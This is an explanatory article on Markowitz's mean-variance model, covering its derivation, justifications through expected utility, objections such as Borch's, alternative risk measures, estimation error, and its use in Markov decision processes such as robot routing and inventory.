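# Markowitz's mean-variance model and its use in non-financial sequential decisions

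## What is the mean-variance model, and what is a sequential decision?

The mean-variance model is a method for choosing among options whose outcomes are uncertain. It scores each option by its average outcome, minus a penalty that grows with how widely the outcome varies. The American economist Harry Markowitz set it out in *Portfolio Selection* (1952), an article about choosing shares, and he received a third of the 1990 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics for this work. Engineers, operations researchers and computer scientists have since applied the model to non-financial problems, such as how much inventory a warehouse should hold or which path a robot should take. Most of these problems are sequential, meaning that one choice leads to a situation in which the decision-maker has to choose again. The 1952 model covers only a single choice, so people who applied it to sequential problems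 had to change it.

### Mean, variance, covariance, correlation

Suppose a field yields either 2 or 6 tonnes of wheat, with equal odds. The expected value of the yield, or mean, is 4 tonnes, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Both outcomes are 2 tonnes from the mean, so the variance is 4 tonnes squared. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 2 tonnes, in the same unit as the yield.

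The covariance of two uncertain quantities is the average, over all possible outcomes, of the product of their deviations from their means. If a second field in the same valley has the same odds and always has droughts at the same times, both deviations are +2 or both are −2, and the covariance is 4. If the second field is in another country with unrelated weather, positive and negative products cancel and the covariance is zero. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. The correlation is 1 for the two fields in the valley and 0 for the fields in different countries.

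A farmer who owns two such fields expects 8 tonnes in total, wherever the fields are. The variance of the total is the sum of the two fields' variances plus twice their covariance. This comes to 16 for neighbouring fields and 8 for distant ones, so owning distant fields halves the variance without reducing the expected harvest.

### Why expected return is not enough

Markowitz began with the rule that an investor should maximise expected return, where "return" means an asset's percentage gain. A portfolio's expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns of its shares, so it can never exceed the highest of them. An investor who follows this rule therefore puts all the money into the share with the highest expected return. If several shares tie for the highest, any mixture of them is as good as any one of them, but no better, so the rule never favours spreading money over holding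 the best single share. Investors do spread their money, though, and this seems sensible, so Markowitz rejected the rule both as a description of what investors do and as advice.

The economist John Burr Williams argued in 1938 that an investor could hold many shares with the same high expected return and rely on the law of large numbers (the tendency of an average of many independent outcomes to settle near its mean) to remove the risk. Markowitz replied that share returns are not independent and are "too intercorrelated" for diversification to remove all the variance.

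A little arithmetic makes the reply concrete. Put equal amounts into n shares, each with standard deviation σ and each pair with correlation ρ. The variance of the portfolio is then

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

As the number of shares grows, the σ²/n term shrinks towards zero, but the rest of the variance approaches ρσ². Markowitz used the example of a portfolio of sixty railway shares. If each has a standard deviation of 20% and the correlations are 0.5 (figures chosen for illustration), the portfolio's standard deviation is 14.3%, and even infinitely many railways would only reduce it to 14.1%. With ten companies from dissimilar industries, the same individual standard deviations and correlations of 0.1, it is 8.7%. How the shares move together is what matters, and the number of shares is a poor guide to that.

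Markowitz's mean-variance rule treats expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable. It leads to diversified portfolios for a wide range of inputs, but not all. Markowitz accepted that if one share had a far higher expected return and a lower variance than every other, the rule would put all the money in it. Whether variance is the right thing to avoid depends on the distribution of outcomes and the decision-maker's preferences.

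### The portfolio formulas

Write w for the list of weights, meaning the fraction of the money in each asset, and μ for the list of expected returns. The covariance matrix Σ is a square table with the variances of the assets on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair everywhere else. The portfolio then has

mean w'μ and variance w'Σw.

The expression w'μ is shorthand for multiplying each weight by its expected return and adding up. Similarly, w'Σw means: for every pair of assets, multiply their two weights by their covariance, and add up the results, counting each asset paired with itself. The mean-variance objective is to make

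w'μ − λw'Σw

as large as possible. The number λ is the risk-aversion coefficient, the amount of expected outcome that the decision-maker gives up to remove one unit of variance. At λ = 0 the objective collapses into the rule that Markowitz rejected.

An investor can also set a ceiling on the variance and maximise the mean within that limit. Boyd, Johansson and colleagues point out in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (2024) that varying the ceiling traces the same curve of best trade-offs as varying λ. They find the ceiling easier to interpret than λ because it is a target level of risk.

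If nothing restricts the weights, the best portfolio follows from elementary calculus. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives μ = 2λΣw, and so

w = (1/2λ) Σ⁻¹μ,

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The proportions between the assets come entirely from Σ⁻¹μ. Two investors with the same beliefs and different values of λ hold the same mixture of risky assets, one of them more of it and the other less, and leave the rest in cash (taken here to earn nothing) or borrow. When the assets are uncorrelated, the weight of each is just its mean divided by 2λ times its variance.

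Boyd and colleagues show that if the weights must sum to one, the formula still holds with the same constant added to every expected return. If the investor may not hold negative amounts, there is no simple formula, and a computer has to search for the best weights. Numerical methods for this search appeared in the late 1950s. In 1963, a portfolio problem with 100 assets still took 33 minutes to solve, but according to Boyd and colleagues it now takes microseconds. The inverse in the formula makes the weights sensitive to errors in the inputs, especially when some assets are nearly identical.

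### A worked example and the efficient frontier

Suppose a share fund has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, a bond fund has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and their correlation is zero. A cautious investor might put everything into bonds. Moving 20% of the money into shares raises the expected return to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 6% = 6.8%. The variance becomes 0.2² × 0.04 + 0.8² × 0.01 = 0.008, which is a standard deviation of 8.9%. The mixture therefore has a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation than bonds alone, even though shares are riskier than bonds.

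The mixture has a lower variance than bonds alone because the variance formula squares each weight. Moving a fifth of the money from bonds to shares cuts the bonds' contribution to the variance from 0.01 to 0.0064, while the shares add only 0.0016. Mixing reduces risk only if the two funds do not move together too closely. At a correlation of 0.5, the same mixture has a standard deviation of 10.6%, and at that correlation or higher, no mixture of the two has a lower standard deviation than bonds alone.

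| Money in shares | Mean | Standard deviation | Best choice when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | never |
| 20% | 6.8% | 8.9% | extremely large |
| 40% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 2 |
| 60% | 8.4% | 12.6% | 1 |
| 100% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 0.5 or less |

The efficient frontier is the set of options for which no other option has a higher mean without more variance. In the example, it runs from 20% in shares to 100%. Mixtures with less than 20% in shares, including bonds alone, are not on the frontier. A mixture with 40% in shares, for instance, has the same standard deviation as bonds alone and an expected return 1.6 percentage points higher. The mathematics doesn't determine which point on the frontier to choose. Markowitz proposed computing the attainable combinations of mean and variance, showing them to the investor, and letting the investor choose. Choosing λ is a way to make that choice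 in advance.

### The units of λ

The values of λ in the table apply only if returns are written as fractions, so that 10% is 0.10. If someone enters the same returns as percentage points, every outcome is 100 times as large, so the mean grows by a factor of 100 and the variance by 100², or 10,000. An investor who keeps λ = 2 then makes the penalty 100 times as large relative to the mean. The best holding of shares falls from 40% to 20.2%, even though neither the funds nor the investor has changed.

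In general, multiplying all outcomes by c multiplies the mean by c and the variance by c², so the decision-maker has to divide λ by c to keep the same preferences. λ is therefore measured in the inverse of the outcome's unit, such as per tonne for wheat or per minute for travel time. A value such as λ = 2 has no clear meaning without the scale of the outcomes. A careful analyst can avoid this problem in finance because returns have a natural scale, but in many of the later uses the outcomes are points that a designer made up, with no natural scale.

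### Forerunners, and the book of 1959

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had essentially proposed mean-variance analysis before Markowitz, in 1940, for an insurer deciding how much of its risk to pass on to other insurers. Markowitz describes this work in *De Finetti Scoops Markowitz*. De Finetti computed the efficient frontier for uncorrelated risks. He explained why correlated risks mattered, but he had no algorithm for them, and one of his conjectures about the solution was wrong.

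In 1952 the British economist A. D. Roy independently published the same formula for the variance of a portfolio. *A History of the Theory of Investments* (Rubinstein, 2006) recounts that Roy recommended a specific portfolio on the frontier instead of leaving the choice to the investor. He asked for a "disaster level" d, a return the investor badly wants to stay above, and recommended the portfolio with the largest value of (mean − d) / standard deviation. If returns follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, this portfolio has the smallest chance of ending below d. When d is zero, Roy's portfolio again has the proportions Σ⁻¹μ. In the example above, that portfolio holds about 29% in shares and has a 22% chance of losing money, compared with 27% for bonds alone and 31% for shares alone. Markowitz later wrote that Roy could claim an equal share of the credit for portfolio theory.

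Markowitz's 1959 book expanded the article and in places moved away from it. Rubinstein lists what was new. Markowitz now recommended semivariance, which counts only unfavourable deviations, as a better measure of risk than variance. He tied the choice of portfolio to expected utility, the average of how much the decision-maker values each outcome. He also showed how to plan over many periods by dynamic programming, a technique that solves the last decision first and works backwards. This plan maximised expected utility, which is an important difference from maximising a many-period version of mean minus λ times variance.

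### Decisions that follow one another

In Markowitz's 1952 model, the investor chooses the portfolio weights once and then observes the result. In a sequential decision, each choice helps determine the situation in which the next one is made, and the decision-maker learns something between choices. The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions (what the decision-maker can do in each state) and rewards (positive or negative numbers received after each action). The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of how the decision-maker reached the current state.

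*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) describes a process with a fixed number of steps. At each step, the decision-maker observes the state and chooses an action, and chance then determines the reward and the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The simplest kind depends only on the current state and the time. The paper also allows policies that depend on the reward collected so far or on the whole history, and policies that choose actions at random.

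The total reward is what one run accumulates:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number above 0 and at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late counts as 8.1; at γ = 1 delay costs nothing. (Finance papers sometimes write γ for the risk-aversion coefficient, and papers on machine learning often call the total reward the "return". Both habits cause confusion.)

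*An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates all the parts with a small maze. The state is the square the agent stands on, and the actions are moves to neighbouring squares. The agent loses one point per step and gains a fixed bonus for reaching the goal. At one square on the short route, the loss is random but still averages one point. A longer route avoids that square. A policy here is a route. An agent that maximises expected total reward takes the short one. An agent that also dislikes variance may take the longer one, because its total reward is the same on every run.

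For example, suppose the short route takes 8 steps and the long one 12, without discounting, and the random square gives −11 or +9 with equal odds, for a mean of −1 and a variance of 100. The detour lowers expected reward by 4 and variance by 100, so it is the better choice whenever λ is above 0.04. At λ = 0.1, the agent takes the detour. If the designer divides every reward by ten, the detour lowers expected reward by 0.4 and variance by only 1, so at the same λ the agent goes through the random square instead. Luo and colleagues warn that rescaling the rewards can change which policy is best in this way. In an MDP without variance in the objective, dividing all rewards by ten would not change the best policy.

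### What carries over from Markowitz

As in Markowitz's model, the objective for an MDP is the mean of G minus λ times the variance of G, where the variance is over repeated runs of the same policy. The variance of G is the sum, over all pairs of time steps, of the covariance between the two rewards multiplied by their discount weights, which has the same form as w'Σw. But the decision variables differ. In Markowitz's static problem, they are the percentages invested, and the means and variances are known, according to *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017). In an MDP, the weights are fixed powers of γ, and changing the policy changes the means and covariances themselves, so the solution with Σ⁻¹μ, which requires a fixed μ and Σ, does not apply.

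Investors also make decisions repeatedly, and in practice they mostly solve the one-period problem afresh each time. Boyd and colleagues call this a greedy method because it ignores later decisions. They argue that it does little harm in trading, where tests against bounds on the best possible plan showed almost nothing to gain from planning ahead, but that greedy methods can do much worse elsewhere. The maze is probably one such case, because an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to start on a detour.

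Most non-financial uses keep the trade-off between mean and variance but drop the covariances between options. The maze is one example. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give another, a manufacturing process that deposits material on a surface. The engineer wants to deposit as much as possible but also wants the finished components to be alike, and so keeps the variance of the amount low. Stock-keeping, which *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) names as a typical application, is a third example when the manager compares whole ordering policies by the mean and variance of their total reward.

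The covariances between options drop out because the decision-maker follows one policy at a time. A robot, for example, can't split itself between two routes. Choosing a route at random is no substitute for splitting, as the example of the two funds shows. An investor who puts 20% into shares and 80% into bonds has a mean return of 6.8% and a standard deviation of 8.9%. An investor with a 20% chance of buying only shares and an 80% chance of buying only bonds has the same mean but a standard deviation of 12.7%, because a good result in one fund can't offset a bad result in the other when the investor holds only one.

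Both parts of the model still apply when the decision-maker can divide a budget. Fabozzi, Jacobs and Levy (2024), in *Editors' Introduction*, mention work by Sam Savage and Ben Ball, who applied Markowitz's ideas to portfolios of oil exploration and production projects. A company can take a fifth of one field and a tenth of another. Because the returns on all the fields depend on the price of oil, the company has the same reason to look at covariances as the holder of sixty railway shares.

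## When is it reasonable to judge a risky option by mean and variance alone?

Two options can have the same mean and variance but carry very different risks. Suppose one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 9 with probability 0.1, while the other loses 1 with probability 0.9 and pays 9 with probability 0.1. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 9, so the mean-variance objective scores them equally at every λ. However, a decision-maker who would be ruined by a loss of 9 has good reason to prefer the second. Ignoring everything except mean and variance therefore needs a justification, which economists usually look for in expected utility theory.

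### Expected utility

A utility function u assigns each outcome x a number u(x) that measures how much the decision-maker values it, and the expected-utility rule ranks options by their average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms acts as if following this rule. A risk-averse decision-maker has a concave utility function, meaning each extra unit of outcome adds less utility than the one before.

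Under the independence axiom, someone who likes A and B equally must also like a gamble between A and C as much as a gamble with the same odds between B and C. Johnstone and Lindley (2013) point out in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* that such a person must therefore also be indifferent between A, B and a coin toss that decides between them.

The mean-variance objective violates this. At λ = 0.1, a guaranteed payment of 1 scores 1, and so does an option with mean 3 and variance 20. A fair coin toss between them has mean 2 and variance 11 (the average of the two variances, plus 1 because the means differ), so it scores only 0.9. Mean minus λ times variance therefore can't be the average of any utility function. The option with the best mean-variance score may still be the best, or nearly the best, for someone with a sensible utility function.

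### Quadratic utility

If u(x) = 2ax − x², expected utility is

2aμ − μ² − σ²,

where μ is the option's mean and σ² its variance. Nothing else about the distribution matters. Johnstone and Lindley report that quadratic utility is the only kind for which this is true whatever the outcomes look like.

If an option with mean m maximises mean minus λ times variance, it also maximises expected quadratic utility with the constant a = m + 1/(2λ). This constant depends on m, and Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026) note in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* that nobody knows the right constant before solving the problem.

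Quadratic utility has two well-known flaws. The first is that it peaks at x = a, the satiation point, and then falls, so beyond a the decision-maker would rather have less. Satiation sets in at 1/(2λ) above the mean. An investor with λ = 2 who holds the mixture of 40% shares and 60% bonds from the earlier example has a mean return of 7.6% and reaches satiation at 32.6%, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so it rarely matters. In the maze, an agent with λ = 0.1 reaches satiation at 5 points above the mean, but the lucky result at the random square is 10 points above it.

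The other flaw is that quadratic utility makes absolute risk aversion rise with wealth, whereas richer people usually worry less about a fixed gamble. Economists measure absolute risk aversion by −u″(x)/u′(x), which for quadratic utility is 1/(a − x) and grows as x approaches a. If a = 100, a person with wealth 0 would pay 0.50 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses 10, a person with wealth 50 would pay 0.99, and a person with wealth 90 would pay 4.14.

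### Normal and elliptical outcomes

The other exact justification restricts the distribution of outcomes but allows almost any utility function. A normal distribution is fully determined by its mean and variance, so if every option's outcome is normally distributed, expected utility depends only on those two numbers. If share returns are jointly normal, the return on any portfolio of those shares is normal too. James Tobin used this argument in 1958.

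One special case gives the mean-variance objective exactly. With exponential utility, u(x) = 1 − exp(−κx), and normal outcomes, ranking by expected utility is the same as ranking by μ − κσ²/2, so λ is κ/2. (Control engineers also use exponential utility directly, without assuming normality.)

In 1983 Gary Chamberlain, and separately Joel Owen and Ramon Rabinovitch, extended the argument to elliptical distributions, which are joint distributions whose lines of equal probability are ellipses. The normal distribution is one example, and others have fatter or thinner tails. Student's t-distribution is elliptical and has fat tails, so Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, is wrong to say that elliptical distributions exclude them, though right that they exclude skewness. Mean and variance can be enough even when returns are skewed. Schuhmacher,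 Kohrs and Auer (2021), in *Justifying Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection when Asset Returns Are Skewed*, proved that when a risk-free asset exists, mean and variance determine the whole distribution of every portfolio's return if and only if asset returns follow a specific skewed relative of the elliptical family.

A weaker condition is enough when a decision-maker compares options one at a time, as in most non-financial problems: all the distributions must have the same shape and differ only in centre and width. The sum of many small, nearly independent rewards is close to normal, so the condition may roughly hold for total reward. It fails when one rare event, such as a machine breaking down, dominates the total.

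Gambles between options also pose a difficulty, because a coin toss between two normally distributed options is usually not normally distributed. Johnstone and Lindley describe a defence by the economists John Chipman and David Baron. Instead of taking a gamble between A and B, a risk-averse investor can do better by splitting the money between them in proportion to the gamble's probabilities, so gambles can be ignored. But this defence assumes that the options are divisible, and routes and policies are not. Even without a deliberate gamble, a policy often produces a mixture, because an early chance event decides which of two very different futures follows.

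### The approximate justification

Most real outcomes aren't elliptical and hardly anyone has quadratic utility, so much depends on how good an approximation mean and variance give. Near the mean μ, a smooth utility function is roughly

u(x) ≈ u(μ) + u′(μ)(x − μ) + ½u″(μ)(x − μ)².

Deviations from the mean average to zero, so the middle term drops out and expected utility is about

u(μ) + ½u″(μ)σ².

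The decision-maker would then value the option about as much as a certain amount μ − ½rσ², where r is absolute risk aversion at the mean. This has the form of the mean-variance objective with λ = r/2.

The quadratic approximation to utility is good if outcomes stay close to the mean. For example, expanding logarithmic utility, log(1 + R), around zero gives R − R²/2, where R is a return. At a return of 40%, the true utility is 0.336 and the approximation is 0.320. At 200%, which triples one's money, the true utility is 1.10 but the approximation is 0, the same as for no return at all.

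A subtler problem is that λ changes from option to option, because r depends on the mean. According to Whelan, textbook derivations avoid this by assuming that the expected gain over the risk-free asset is close to zero. He drops that assumption and expands around the wealth of an investor who takes no risk. The penalty then falls on the average squared gain instead of the variance, but the best mixture of risky assets is still proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, with slightly less invested in it. Whelan also added the next term of the expansion, which captures skewness, and tested it on US monthly data from 1926 to 2026. In a choice between shares and bonds, the extra term raised shares from 40.2% of the risky holdings to at most 41.6%. Among ten industries, no industry's weight changed by more than about 4 percentage points.

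### The test by Levy and Markowitz

Haim Levy and Harry Markowitz tested the approximation in 1979. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, summarises what they did. They treated historical returns as if they were the true distributions and calculated average utility under logarithmic, power and exponential utility functions. Then they calculated a second figure from only the mean and variance of each distribution, and correlated the two across the distributions. For logarithmic utility the correlations were:

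| Distributions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Annual returns of 149 investment companies | 0.997 |
| Annual returns of 97 single shares | 0.880 |
| Monthly returns of the same shares | 0.995 |
| Annual returns of 19 random portfolios of five or six shares | 0.998 |

Judging by mean and variance alone worked worst for single shares held over a whole year, because their returns are the most spread out. A little diversification or a shorter period removed most of the error.

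For the investment companies, the correlation was at least 0.997 for every utility function except the three most risk-averse exponential ones, for which it fell to 0.949, 0.855 and 0.447. Levy and Markowitz called the most risk-averse function pathological, because an investor with it would prefer a certain 10% return to an even chance of no return or a gain, however large. The objection is fair for most investors, but a designer who wants a machine to avoid one terrible outcome, almost whatever else it must give up, may want roughly these preferences, and the mean-variance approximation is poor for them.

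Correlation is also a weak test, because a high correlation across many distributions doesn't measure how much an investor loses by making the wrong choice. Paul Samuelson asked how large that loss was. Kritzman (2014), in *Risk-Return Analysis*, describes how he and two colleagues calculated it for portfolios of five asset classes, three of which had clearly non-normal returns. An investor with logarithmic utility and $100 million lost about $50 a month by using mean and variance instead of the full distribution. A more aggressive investor lost $222.

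Options on shares are the standard counterexample, because their payoffs are very lopsided. Markowitz cites a 1994 study by Walter Hlawitschka in reply, in which the mean-variance approximation worked well for portfolios of ten call options each, with 10% of the money in Treasury securities. So the method still works for options if the investor holds enough of them. Markowitz accepts that it can do badly when the investor borrows heavily, because borrowing spreads outcomes far from the mean. He rejects Otto Loistl's criticism of the method because Loistl entered a 30% gain as 30 instead of 0.3, which made returns 100 times too large.

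All of this evidence comes from financial returns, most of it from diversified holdings. It is weak support for using mean and variance to control a robot or run a warehouse, where the distribution of total reward can have any shape. An engineer who can simulate policies can easily repeat the test there by calculating the average utility of each policy and checking whether the mean-variance choice comes close to the best.

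### Borch's objection

Suppose option A gives 1 for certain, and option B gives 1 with probability 0.99 and 101 with probability 0.01. B is never worse than A and is sometimes much better, so anyone who prefers more of the outcome should choose B. But B has a mean of 2 and a variance of 99. If the score is the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 0.1, B scores 2 − 9.9 = −7.9 and A scores 1, so A ranks higher.

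Lowering λ only makes the problem start at larger prizes. Adding a prize z with probability p raises the mean by pz and the variance by p(1 − p)z², so it lowers the score whenever λ(1 − p)z is above 1. For any positive λ, a large enough prize will do this.

B stochastically dominates A, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every level and a higher chance for some. The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch built a general objection on such cases in 1969. He showed that if someone claims to be indifferent between two different pairs of mean and variance, it is possible to construct two lotteries with those means and variances, one of which is obviously better than the other. In an example from Johnstone and Lindley, one ticket pays 25 or −5 with equal odds and another pays 45 or −5. Their means are 10 and 20 and their variances 225 and 625, so they tie at λ = 0.025,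 and the worse ticket scores higher at any larger λ. Borch concluded that mean-variance analysis "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice".

Baron answered in 1977 that the problem is quadratic utility. One of Borch's two lotteries always has a payoff beyond the satiation point. At λ = 0.025 that point is 20 above the mean, and the prize of 45 is 25 above it. If no option can pay more than the satiation point, the paradox disappears. Johnstone and Lindley agree with Baron, but add that the ceiling has to apply to every possible payoff, not just the means. They also admit that excluding high payoffs is awkward, because those often interest the decision-maker most. Normal distributions also avoid the problem. One normal option can dominate another only if it has the same variance and a higher mean, and the mean-variance objective ranks such a pair correctly.

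Levy and Marshall Sarnat proposed a filter that discards every option that another option dominates before applying the mean-variance rule to the rest. This works for A and B but fails after a small change in the payments. If B's lower payment is 0.99 instead of 1, B no longer dominates A, so the filter keeps both, and B still scores about −7.9. The filter also requires the full distribution of every option, which removes much of the appeal of using only the mean and variance.

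### Markowitz's replies

Markowitz considered it reasonable to use mean and variance alone when a careful choice from the efficient frontier approximately maximises expected utility for a wide variety of risk-averse utility functions. He never claimed that variance was right for every distribution. In his 1959 book, he recommended semivariance but defended variance as a familiar approximation that was easy to compute. He also became impatient with critics who said that his method assumes normal returns or quadratic utility. In *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility* (2014), he says they confuse sufficient conditions with necessary ones.

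This is a good answer to the objection that the method needs normality, but it doesn't make A better than B. Whether mean and variance are enough becomes an empirical question about which options are available. They are mostly adequate for diversified portfolios, but clearly not for an option with a rare, huge payoff.

### Repairs and their costs

Semivariance is the average squared shortfall from either the mean or a fixed target, with outcomes above that level counted as zero. Using a fixed target solves the dominance problem, since a windfall can't create a shortfall. Using the mean doesn't, because a large enough windfall raises the mean so far that ordinary outcomes count as shortfalls. In either version, computing a portfolio's semivariance requires the joint distribution of all the assets, not just their variances and covariances. For symmetric distributions, semivariance from the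 mean is half the variance, so this extra work doesn't change which portfolio the investor chooses.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst given fraction of cases, say the worst 5%. It belongs to the coherent risk measures, which Philippe Artzner and colleagues defined in 1999 by four requirements. An option that is better in every case must not count as riskier. Adding a certain amount must lower the risk by that amount. Doubling the stakes must double the risk, and combining two positions must not create more risk than the two had separately. Variance fails the first of these, and it fails the third because doubling the stakes quadruples it. With CVaR, a designer who divides all rewards by ten doesn't change which policy is best. (The same is true of the Gini deviation, half the average gap between two random runs, which Luo and colleagues propose for learning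 agents.)

CVaR, however, ignores everything outside the worst cases. At 5%, A and B tie, so the decision-maker has to consider the mean as well to prefer B. Estimating CVaR from simulated runs is also inefficient, because only one run in twenty falls in the tail. *Portfolio analysis with mean-CVaR and mean-CVaR-skewness criteria based on mean–variance mixture models* (2021) notes that CVaR has a simple formula for elliptical outcomes. In that case, it equals the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so the options it favors lie on the mean-variance frontier. Markowitz challenged supporters of such measures either to reject expected utility openly or to show that their measure approximates it better than variance does. In 2012 he knew of no one who had tried. According to Kritzman, a sympathetic reviewer, Markowitz and Kenneth Blay then compared several measures, including CVaR,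 on many asset classes and found no good reason to abandon variance.

Monotone mean-variance preferences, which Fabio Maccheroni and colleagues introduced in 2009, stay closest to the original. They agree with the ordinary objective when no outcome is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, and correct it otherwise. Černý (2019), in *Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation*, gave the correction an intuitive form, which Cacciamani and colleagues extend to any λ. The score of an outcome X is the largest value of

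mean(X − Y) − λ variance(X − Y)

over all Y that are never negative. The decision-maker may, on paper, throw away part of any windfall before calculating the score. At λ = 0.1 the best plan for option B is to keep 6.05 of the 101 and discard the rest. B then has a mean of 1.051 and a variance of 0.253 and scores 1.025, slightly more than A. In the maze, the correction makes the random square look less bad at λ = 0.1 (7.5 points below its mean instead of 10), but the detour costs only 4, so the agent still takes it.

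However, the discarded part doesn't affect the score, so a prize of 2,001 scores the same as a prize of 101. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* that a rational person would always take the larger prize. They modify the score so that each extra unit of outcome adds at least a minimum amount. The decision-maker has to choose both λ and this minimum in advance, and the minimum may differ for each state of the world.

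The table compares the rules at λ = 0.1. Option A scores 1 under all of them.

| Rule | 1, or 101 with probability 0.01 | 1, or 2,001 with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus λ × variance | −7.9 | −3,939 |
| Mean minus λ × semivariance from the mean | 1.90 | −18.6 |
| Mean minus λ × semivariance below 1 | 2 | 21 |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Monotone mean-variance | 1.025 | 1.025 |
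| Strictly monotone, minimum 0.1 | 1.12 | 3.02 |

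## Why do mean-variance choices go wrong when the inputs are estimated?

The examples so far have used means, variances and covariances as if the decision-maker knew them exactly. In practice, an investor estimates them from past returns, and an engineer estimates them from measurements or simulated runs. Estimation error is the gap between the true values and those estimated from limited data. The errors of many options mostly don't cancel out, because an optimiser (a program that searches for the best mean-variance score) chooses between options using the same figures that contain the errors.

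### Error maximisation

An option can look good because it is good or because it was lucky in the period the data cover. The top-ranked options tend to be both good and lucky. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, called this the major problem with mean-variance optimisation and warned that the results could be worse than putting equal amounts into everything.

Suppose ten uncorrelated shares have the same true expected return and a standard deviation of 20%. After ten years, the average return of each share has a typical error of 20%/√10, or 6.3 percentage points. An investor who buys the share with the highest average will overestimate its expected return by 9.7 points on average. With a hundred such shares, the overestimate grows to 15.9 points, although each average is as accurate as before.

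Broadie, in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters* (1993), simulated how estimation error affects a whole efficient frontier. He invented five securities with known means, standard deviations and correlations, generated 24 months of returns, and estimated the inputs from those returns. He then compared three frontiers. The true frontier uses the true inputs, and the estimated frontier, which is the one an investor would see, uses the estimated inputs. The "actual" frontier takes the portfolios on the estimated frontier and recalculates their risk and return with the true inputs. In his first example, the third security had a true mean return of 1.4% a month but an estimated mean of 4.2%. The portfolio with the highest estimated return therefore held only that security, and it had the lowest true mean return of any portfolio on the actual frontier.

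### How the inverse magnifies small errors

A portfolio optimiser also bets on the differences between assets, and the inverse of the covariance matrix makes these bets large when the assets are similar. For two assets with equal variances and correlation ρ, the formula Σ⁻¹μ gives weights in the proportions

μ₁ − ρμ₂ to μ₂ − ρμ₁.

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the estimated means are 8.0% and 8.5%. The weights are in the ratio 0.35 to 1.30, so the investor puts 21% into the first asset and 79% into the second. If another year of data raises the first estimate to 9.0%, the weights become 77% and 23%, so a change of one percentage point in one estimated mean moves more than half the money. If the assets were uncorrelated, the same change would move the first weight only from 48% to 51%.

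The inverse divides the average of the two means by 1 + ρ, and half the gap between them by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 these divisors are 1.9 and 0.1, so half the gap is weighted 19 times as heavily as the average. This weighting is correct if the gap is real, because buying the asset with the higher expected return and selling the nearly identical one offers a profit on average with little risk. But the gap between two similar estimates may well be mostly noise.

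DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an extreme case. Two assets each have a true mean return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so the best split is half and half. If the investor estimates the first mean as 9%, the formula gives a weight of 635% in the first asset and −535% in the second (a negative weight means short selling, or selling borrowed shares). The investor expects a return of 14.4%, but the true expected return is still 8%, and the standard deviation has risen from 20% to 26%.

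But large errors in the weights can reduce performance only slightly. In the example with the correlation of 0.9, if the true means are 8.0% and 8.5% and both standard deviations are 20%, an investor who wrongly holds 77% and 23% gets a ratio of mean to standard deviation only 3% below the best attainable. With an equal split, the ratio is only 1% below the best.

Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, found the same pattern in larger portfolios. When they allowed short selling, small changes in the asset means could greatly change the portfolio's weights, mean and variance. A surprisingly small increase in one asset's mean drove half the securities out of the portfolio when short selling was banned, but hardly changed the portfolio's expected return or standard deviation.

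Mark Kritzman argued in 2006 that talk of "error maximization" was hype, partly because mistakes among similar assets do little harm. Michaud objected in a 2019 comment that Kritzman's article consisted of two examples. Kritzman's point is sound for investors who can't sell short, but the case with the correlation of 0.99 shows that it fails for those who can. In *Extreme mean-variance solutions*, Grauer (2009) blames extreme weights more on analysts who leave out realistic constraints than on estimation error.

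### Why means are harder to estimate than variances

An average return computed over ten years has the same precision whether the analyst uses annual, monthly or daily data. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, proved this for returns with a constant mean and variance. If σ² is the annual variance, h the number of years and n the number of observations, the estimated mean has variance σ²/h, which doesn't depend on n, while the estimated variance has variance of about 2σ⁴/n.

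The reason is simple if returns are logarithmic, so that the returns of successive days add up. The total over ten years is the logarithm of the last price minus the logarithm of the first. All the prices in between cancel, and watching them adds nothing to what the analyst knows about the mean. They do show how much the price moves around, which is why daily data help with the variance. Merton calculated that the error in a variance estimated from annual data is about nineteen times as large as with daily data over the same period. (Very frequent sampling brings its own errors, because the last trade of the day may have happened an hour before closing time.)

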